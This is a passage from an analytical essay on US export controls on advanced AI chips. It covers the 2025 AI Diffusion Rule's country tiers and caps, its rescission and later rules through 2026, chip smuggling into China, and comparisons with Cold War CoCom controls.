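- National cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips
- Small orders: 26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700 chips

The national cap was a running total for 2025 to 2027 and was the same for every country in the tier, so India had the same allowance as Malta. The small-order limit applied to each buyer in each calendar year. Buyers needed no license for such orders but had to certify that they were within the limit. BIS counted a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by setting up new companies.

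Small orders did not count toward the national cap, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The administration intended this exemption for universities, hospitals and research bodies. But thirty unrelated buyers, each ordering the exempt maximum, could have imported more chips in one year than the cap allowed their country in three. The cap would therefore have done more to stop one company from building a very large cluster than to limit a country's total chips.

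A government could double its country's cap, to about 100,000 H100s, by signing an agreement with the United States. The White House said these agreements would align the other country's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones.

### Trusted operators and closed models

Companies that ran data centers could far exceed the national caps if they applied to become validated end users and BIS vetted them in advance. BIS offered two kinds of approval.

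Companies from the United States or tier 1 could seek universal status, which allowed them to build data centers in any country outside tier 3. They could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power in countries outside the United States and tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in any one of those countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

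Other companies, including those from tier 2, could apply for national status one country at a time. A company with this status could have 633,000,000 TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in a country at the start of 2025, rising to 5,064,000,000 TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. None of this counted against the national cap, so a tier 2 country could end up with several times its cap of 50,000 chips, as long as the operators accepted American conditions.

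Operators with this status had to meet the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, report their chips twice a year, and keep the server areas windowless and either constantly patrolled or fitted with intrusion alarms. They also had to remove Chinese-made AI chips and advanced networking equipment from their supply chains. National applicants had to give BIS a list of their customers as well. BIS wrote that the caps were partly meant to encourage companies to seek this status.

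The rule also introduced a control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that someone could copy to run it elsewhere. It applied only to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, that were trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporters needed a license to send these weights abroad, with an exemption for companies from tier 1 and the United States, and BIS would normally have refused applications for anyone else. The threshold would have risen as open models improved, so that BIS never controlled a closed model trained with less computing than it took to match the best open one.

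### Reasons and objections

The government worried mainly about diversion, and BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries without a license requirement. BIS also argued for controlling quantity, since training the most advanced models took very large clusters and most other uses did not. Keeping those clusters in the United States and a few trusted countries would lower the risk of theft and give officials time to understand each generation of models before the technology spread. The White House added a commercial aim, that the world's AI should run "on American rails."

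Under the rule, a tier 2 country could improve its terms but could not expect to reach tier 1. Nvidia called the rule an overreach that would weaken American competitiveness. The European Commission objected to the restrictions on some of its member states and said that it was in America's interest to let the EU buy chips without limits. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argues that the rule created a two-tiered world order in which a small group of countries would dominate the rest, and that it would probably backfire. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* is more favorable to the design but considers how it might harm allies and partners. In April 2025 CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the government to balance its restrictions with efforts to promote American chips and AI services to allies.

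These objections were strongest against the middle tier. Few critics disputed that China should face controls, but the rule also capped chip exports to countries that the United States had no dispute with. A uniform cap could not account for their size or the risk that chips would be diverted from them. The validated end-user program partly addressed this because it assessed companies individually. But it would also have given the US government a say in how data centers around the world chose suppliers and secured their buildings, which a friendly government might resent as much as the cap.

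### The rescission and its loose ends

Exporters were due to start complying on May 15, 2025. Days before, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). BIS promised a replacement. Because BIS never enforced the caps, there is no evidence on whether they would have reduced diversion or driven buyers to other suppliers.

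The Diffusion Rule's text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, which caused confusion over sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters needed a license to sell them advanced chips, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), while Trump administration officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap. The confusion may have come from the rule's wording, which had narrowed the 2023 clause on Chinese-owned buyers to less powerful chips, presumably because the worldwide license requirement already covered the rest. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was unclear what still covered the most powerful chips.

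Reports of new draft rules with worldwide scope appeared in March 2026. The Commerce Department denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous." 3DTested nonetheless judged in *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* that parts of the reported draft would be more burdensome than the old rule.

### Selling to China again

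Meanwhile, the Trump administration had loosened the controls on China itself. In April 2025 it required a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits for China, but in July it said it would grant those licenses. Nvidia and AMD agreed in August to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent.

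The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the H200 decision into its rules on January 15, 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the level at which the controls begin.

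The conditions were mostly about protecting American supply. An exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay orders from American customers, and that shipments of a chip to China and Macau would not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment before export. The Chinese buyer had to screen its customers for unauthorized remote use.

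This change covered only buyers in China and Macau. Applications to send the same chips to Russia, Iran or any other arms-embargoed country still faced a presumption of denial. Applications to supply a Chinese company's data center outside China did too, so a Chinese firm had a better chance of getting H200s in China than abroad.

### The rules in force at the end of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed the Diffusion Rule's tiers, caps and model-weight control on November 19, 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the new rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with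 writing it.

The earlier controls covered shipments, so a Chinese company could rent computing power from a foreign data center without importing chips. The new rule closes that gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will supply significant computing power to a company based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP, which is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The requirement exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

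BIS also added a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. All five had been in tier 2, but the new requirement has no numerical cap. It does not apply to chips for American-owned companies there, as long as exporters report the sales.

| Destination or buyer | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Most countries, including the old tier 1 and much of tier 2 | No license for the destination |
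| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | License, except for American-owned buyers |
| Other countries covered by the 2023 extension, such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia | License |
| China and Macau | License; case-by-case review up to the H200's class, presumption of denial above it |
| Russia, Iran and the other arms-embargoed countries | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Companies from China or another arms-embargoed country operating elsewhere | License, with a presumption of denial for chips and case-by-case review for large-scale remote access |

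The end of the Diffusion Rule removed a cap on AI chip exports to Poland, India and Switzerland. Malaysia and Singapore can no longer expect a fixed allowance and now depend on BIS's decision about each sale. The commerce secretary can add countries to the group that includes Malaysia and Singapore after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS has warned that governments that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions.

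## What analysts infer from the Cold War case, and how well it fits

Analysts often compare the chip controls with CoCom, but they usually focus on its treatment of the Soviet bloc, as in Brookings' *What the Cold War can teach Washington about Chinese tech tensions* and CSET's *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence*. Fewer writers discuss the China differential, and they say little about the country tiers of 2025. Galeev and Sastry come closest to connecting the two in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. They place the AI Diffusion Rule in an American strategy of technological containment that began early in the Cold War, and they discuss CHINCOM, but they do not compare the differential with the rule's tiers. Gray draws the most from the differential but does not mention the rule.

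### Why the differential held, and how China remembers it

Gray argues that the United States could hold its allies to the differential because they depended on it for security and trusted its guarantees, and because China was economically weak. Japan is the clearest case. Under "intense pressure" from US Defense Secretary Robert Lovett, Japan's representative in Washington conceded that Japan would follow American embargoes, including ones not yet decided. Gray thinks this worked only because Japan was so dependent, and that no ally is as dependent now. The United States has also used up leverage on its allies in unrelated disputes, such as those over Greenland and Canada's sovereignty. Britain resisted the controls in the 1950s partly to protect Hong Kong, and Gray writes that every country now "has its Hong Kong", meaning a commercial reason not to break with China.

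Gray recommends modest aims, lower expectations of allies, and a lasting objective like the one in NSC 41, the 1949 paper on trade with China. This probably gives NSC 41 too much credit, since Washington abandoned the paper's approach within two years.

Galeev and Sastry write that Chinese policy discussions tend to focus on CHINCOM. They stress that CoCom served a long competition with another superpower, while CHINCOM was meant to punish China for fighting in Korea. Few Americans in the 1950s saw China as a technological rival. Galeev and Sastry think Washington now sees China more as it saw the Soviet Union then. If they are right, the differential is a poor guide to what the United States wants from chip controls, though it may be a better guide to how Beijing interprets them. Gray argues that China acts as if the United States would squeeze the Chinese economy after winning the competition,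 as it did during the Korean War, and that temporary pauses in the controls do little to change that expectation.

### Toshiba-Kongsberg and the lessons of CoCom

The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno make the most detailed comparison with CoCom in their 2025 article *Hard Then, Harder Now*. They draw three lessons. First, the list of controlled goods tends to grow, which makes enforcement harder and encourages suppliers to defect. Second, CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. Third, the controls caused bitter quarrels among allies even though conditions for cooperation were good.

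Their opening example is the Toshiba-Kongsberg case. In 1987, American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, which made them harder for NATO to track. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, and a Leningrad shipyard had used them to make the propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

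According to Galeev and Sastry, the sale got past the licensing officials because Norway's trade ministry listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant and Japan's registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not control. *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks 2023) reports that Congress later barred both suppliers from the American market for three years, and cites an estimate that new submarine-tracking capabilities could have cost the Pentagon as much as $8 billion.

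This is good evidence that one country's lax enforcement can tempt another country's firms. But the suppliers sent the machines directly to CoCom's main target rather than through a country with lighter controls, so the case isn't evidence about differentials.

Lind and Mastanduno give three reasons why control lists grow: civilian technology has military uses, presidents use controls to punish unrelated conduct, and politicians do not want to look soft. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, American politicians criticized earlier sales of equipment to a Soviet factory whose trucks the army had used in the invasion. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Washington restricted six Chinese aerospace firms.

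Lind and Mastanduno do not discuss the history of the differential, which only partly fits this lesson. The allies' extra controls on China grew, disappeared, and then returned as a much shorter list that shrank further in the 1970s. The United States also loosened its chip controls on China in January 2026. These events fit Gray's description of repeated reversals better than they fit a pattern of steady growth.

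### The case for joint controls and for tiers

Marks draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. He regards CoCom as an important barrier and wants a new one that includes European and Asian allies. He would strengthen enforcement by letting American exporters sue anyone who evaded the agreed controls and recover three times their losses. But he accepts that controls as broad as CoCom's would be impossible now that China trades so heavily with the West.

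Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein make a similar proposal for a successor to CoCom. Lind and Mastanduno respond that a formal body would force governments to choose publicly between the United States and China. South Korea, for example, might decline to join, and Washington would then have to threaten an ally with sanctions.

FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, defended the tiers. In May 2025 it urged BIS to strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule by defining what a country must do to show its commitment to American foreign policy interests, so that governments would know how to get more computing power. This would answer the complaint that middle-tier countries had no way to move up, but it would also make access depend on foreign policy goals that allies may not share, which Lind and Mastanduno identify as a recurring source of trouble in CoCom.

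### Getting allies to accept different rules

The differential is evidence that allies can accept different rules for different countries, at least for a time. They did so in 1952 because of the Korean War and American pressure, but within a few years of the armistice most of them wanted to end it.

Lind and Mastanduno argue that conditions are now worse in several ways. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate, and has told South Korea it may cut off rare earth minerals if Korean firms use them in equipment for American military contractors. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to limit its exports of chipmaking technology only "under significant duress."

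American bargaining with China adds to the resentment. In *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* (2025), a Texas National Security Review interview about the article, Mastanduno describes how the Trump administration told allies to restrict their sales, then offered to loosen its own controls if China supplied minerals and bought soybeans.

However, the United States needs less consent from other countries to control chips than it needed to control the goods in the differential. Britain could make a forging hammer and ship it to China without American permission. Lind and Mastanduno quote the analyst Emily Kilcrease, who says that virtually no chip can be produced without some American tools or design software. The United States claims authority over foreign-made chips on that basis, so it could write the AI Diffusion Rule without other countries' approval.

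When BIS announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited, among other reasons, tension with partners that the rule had given "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS also called the rule a burden on American industry, so it is hard to know how much the partners' complaints influenced the decision.

### Easier access as a reward

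The preference for China in the 1980s was partly a reward for opposing Moscow. Gray writes that the policy is easy to see, in hindsight, as "tactically sound but strategically flawed." The administrations each had clear reasons to relax controls but disagreed about what relationship they wanted with China. The United States went from a total embargo to selling China weapons in less than two decades.

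The preference for China was useful while it and the United States both opposed the Soviet Union, but it left the United States with few lasting Chinese commitments. Judging from the two sets of rules, the AI Diffusion Rule offered rewards on more specific terms than the 1980s policy did, such as a government's agreement with Washington or, as CSIS notes, a company's decision to cut its supply-chain ties with China. Specific terms would have made a reward easier to withdraw, but chips already delivered would have stayed where they were.

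H200 chip sales are closer to the 1980s preference because the buyer is China itself. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Lind and Mastanduno argue more generally that a government undermines its own aim of limiting a rival's military capabilities when it exchanges controls for concessions on minerals.

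### Leaks through the lighter tier

In the 1950s China obtained many embargoed goods through the Soviet bloc. AI chips have taken a similar route through countries with lighter controls. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of the country's total AI computing power.

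The middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule was meant to address this. CSIS calls it an admission that the United States could not police every route. The caps would instead have left fewer spare chips worldwide for China to obtain. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the new rule, Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND said that BIS could inspect large operators' sites. Signal delays between computers could also help show where a chip was.

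The numbers suggest that the caps could have made large-scale smuggling harder, though no cited author does this calculation:

- Full national caps needed to supply 660,000 H100s: 660,000 ÷ 49,900 ≈ 13
- Exempt small orders needed to supply them: 660,000 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 390

The small-order exemption would have been easier for smugglers to exploit than the country allowances. They would have needed the entire three-year allowance of about 13 countries to get as many chips as about 390 buyers could have obtained in one year by using the exemption to the full, or half as many buyers in two years. Lind and Mastanduno cite American officials who say that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company in days, while investigators may need years to uncover it.

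Another difference from the 1950s, also an inference, is that the United States can ask Malaysia or Singapore to inspect a data center and can offer or withhold chips in return, whereas CoCom could not ask the Soviet Union to stop passing goods to China. However, renting computing power abroad had no equivalent in the trade in rails and machine tools.

FDD (2026) argues that dropping the rule partly suspended controls on sales of advanced chips to Chinese firms, and calls for stronger controls that are easier to enforce.

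### Whether controls slow the target

CoCom probably slowed the Soviet Union, but nobody can say by how much. Lind and Mastanduno cite a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that the controls contributed to an American lead of 2–5 years in electronics. They also cite a later Pentagon calculation that Soviet theft and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s.

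Galeev and Sastry think the Soviet economy was a bigger obstacle than the embargo. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods. At one chemical plant, managers made the British supplier rewrite "open valve A" to specify both hands, the number of turns and the direction. Galeev and Sastry also found that a truck plant, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all compete for the same smuggled IBM computer.

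Chinese firms have been much better at using what they obtain. Lind and Mastanduno point to DeepSeek, whose January 2025 model rivaled leading American ones despite using far fewer and less advanced chips. They suggest that scarcity may have sped up Chinese innovation by forcing engineers to write more efficient code.

The evidence since then is mixed, because China is much further behind in chips than in models. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center in Horinger, one of China's largest, had 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028 and blame export controls for Huawei's lag behind Nvidia. The national gap is similar: about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power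 since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72 percent in the United States.

China is far shorter of chips than of buildings and power, so chips are the likelier bottleneck. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China, over 40 percent of the 56 gigawatts in the United States.

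Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Huawei cannot get the best chipmaking equipment and is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. These findings support controls on equipment and memory more than they support country tiers, which limit where finished chips can go.

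The shortage also weakens the argument that capped countries would have turned to Chinese suppliers. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei did not have enough chips to sell abroad. China in the 1950s had a large alternative supplier in the Soviet Union, but a middle-tier country in 2026 would have struggled to find one.

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This is only a rough measure of China's position, since not all open-weight models are Chinese and Chinese companies may keep better models to themselves. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

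A small gap between American and Chinese models does not show that the controls failed. Parekh (2026), a commentator writing in the newsletter *AI*, attributes China's progress largely to smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad, and training on the outputs of American models. If so, China kept up partly by getting around the controls, and the restrictions of November 2026 should widen the gap if they prevent this. If efficient engineering accounts for most of the progress, the restrictions will make less difference.

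### Where the two systems differ

The following comparison is an inference from the rules and the historical documents.

| | China differential, 1952–1957 | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the rules | CoCom's members, by consensus | The United States alone |
| Who was ranked | Two adversaries, with China below the Soviet bloc | Allies, most other countries, then arms-embargoed countries |
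| What was limited | Listed goods, with quotas on some of those for the Soviet bloc | Advanced AI chips, with caps on total computing power, and closed model weights |
| How buyers were classified | Mainly by destination | By destination and by the location of their headquarters |
| How it ended | Britain withdrew and the other allies followed | A new administration dropped it before enforcing it |

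The largest difference from the CoCom case is that the 2025 tiers ranked friendly countries against one another. CoCom's members argued about lost trade, but they did not insult a partner by placing stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the 2025 tiers as based on each country's relationship with the United States. Poland and Portugal therefore learned from their lower placement that Washington trusted them less than it trusted their neighbors.

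The need for consensus made the differential slow to change and then easy to break, since the other members could not stop Britain from abandoning it. No foreign government could have ended the AI Diffusion Rule that way, but the rule depended on a single American administration and lasted four months.

CoCom restricted quantities as well as kinds of goods, which weakens the contrast with the 2025 chip controls. Its List II set quotas on exports to the Soviet bloc and embargoed the same goods for China, which resembles the treatment of the middle and bottom tiers in 2025. But CoCom's quotas applied to particular products, while the 2025 caps applied to the combined performance of all controlled chips.

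The American computer tiers of 1996 are a closer precedent for the AI Diffusion Rule than the differential is. The United States set them on its own and ranked friends, neutral countries and rivals on one scale. They had no national caps, however, and they put China and Russia in the same tier.
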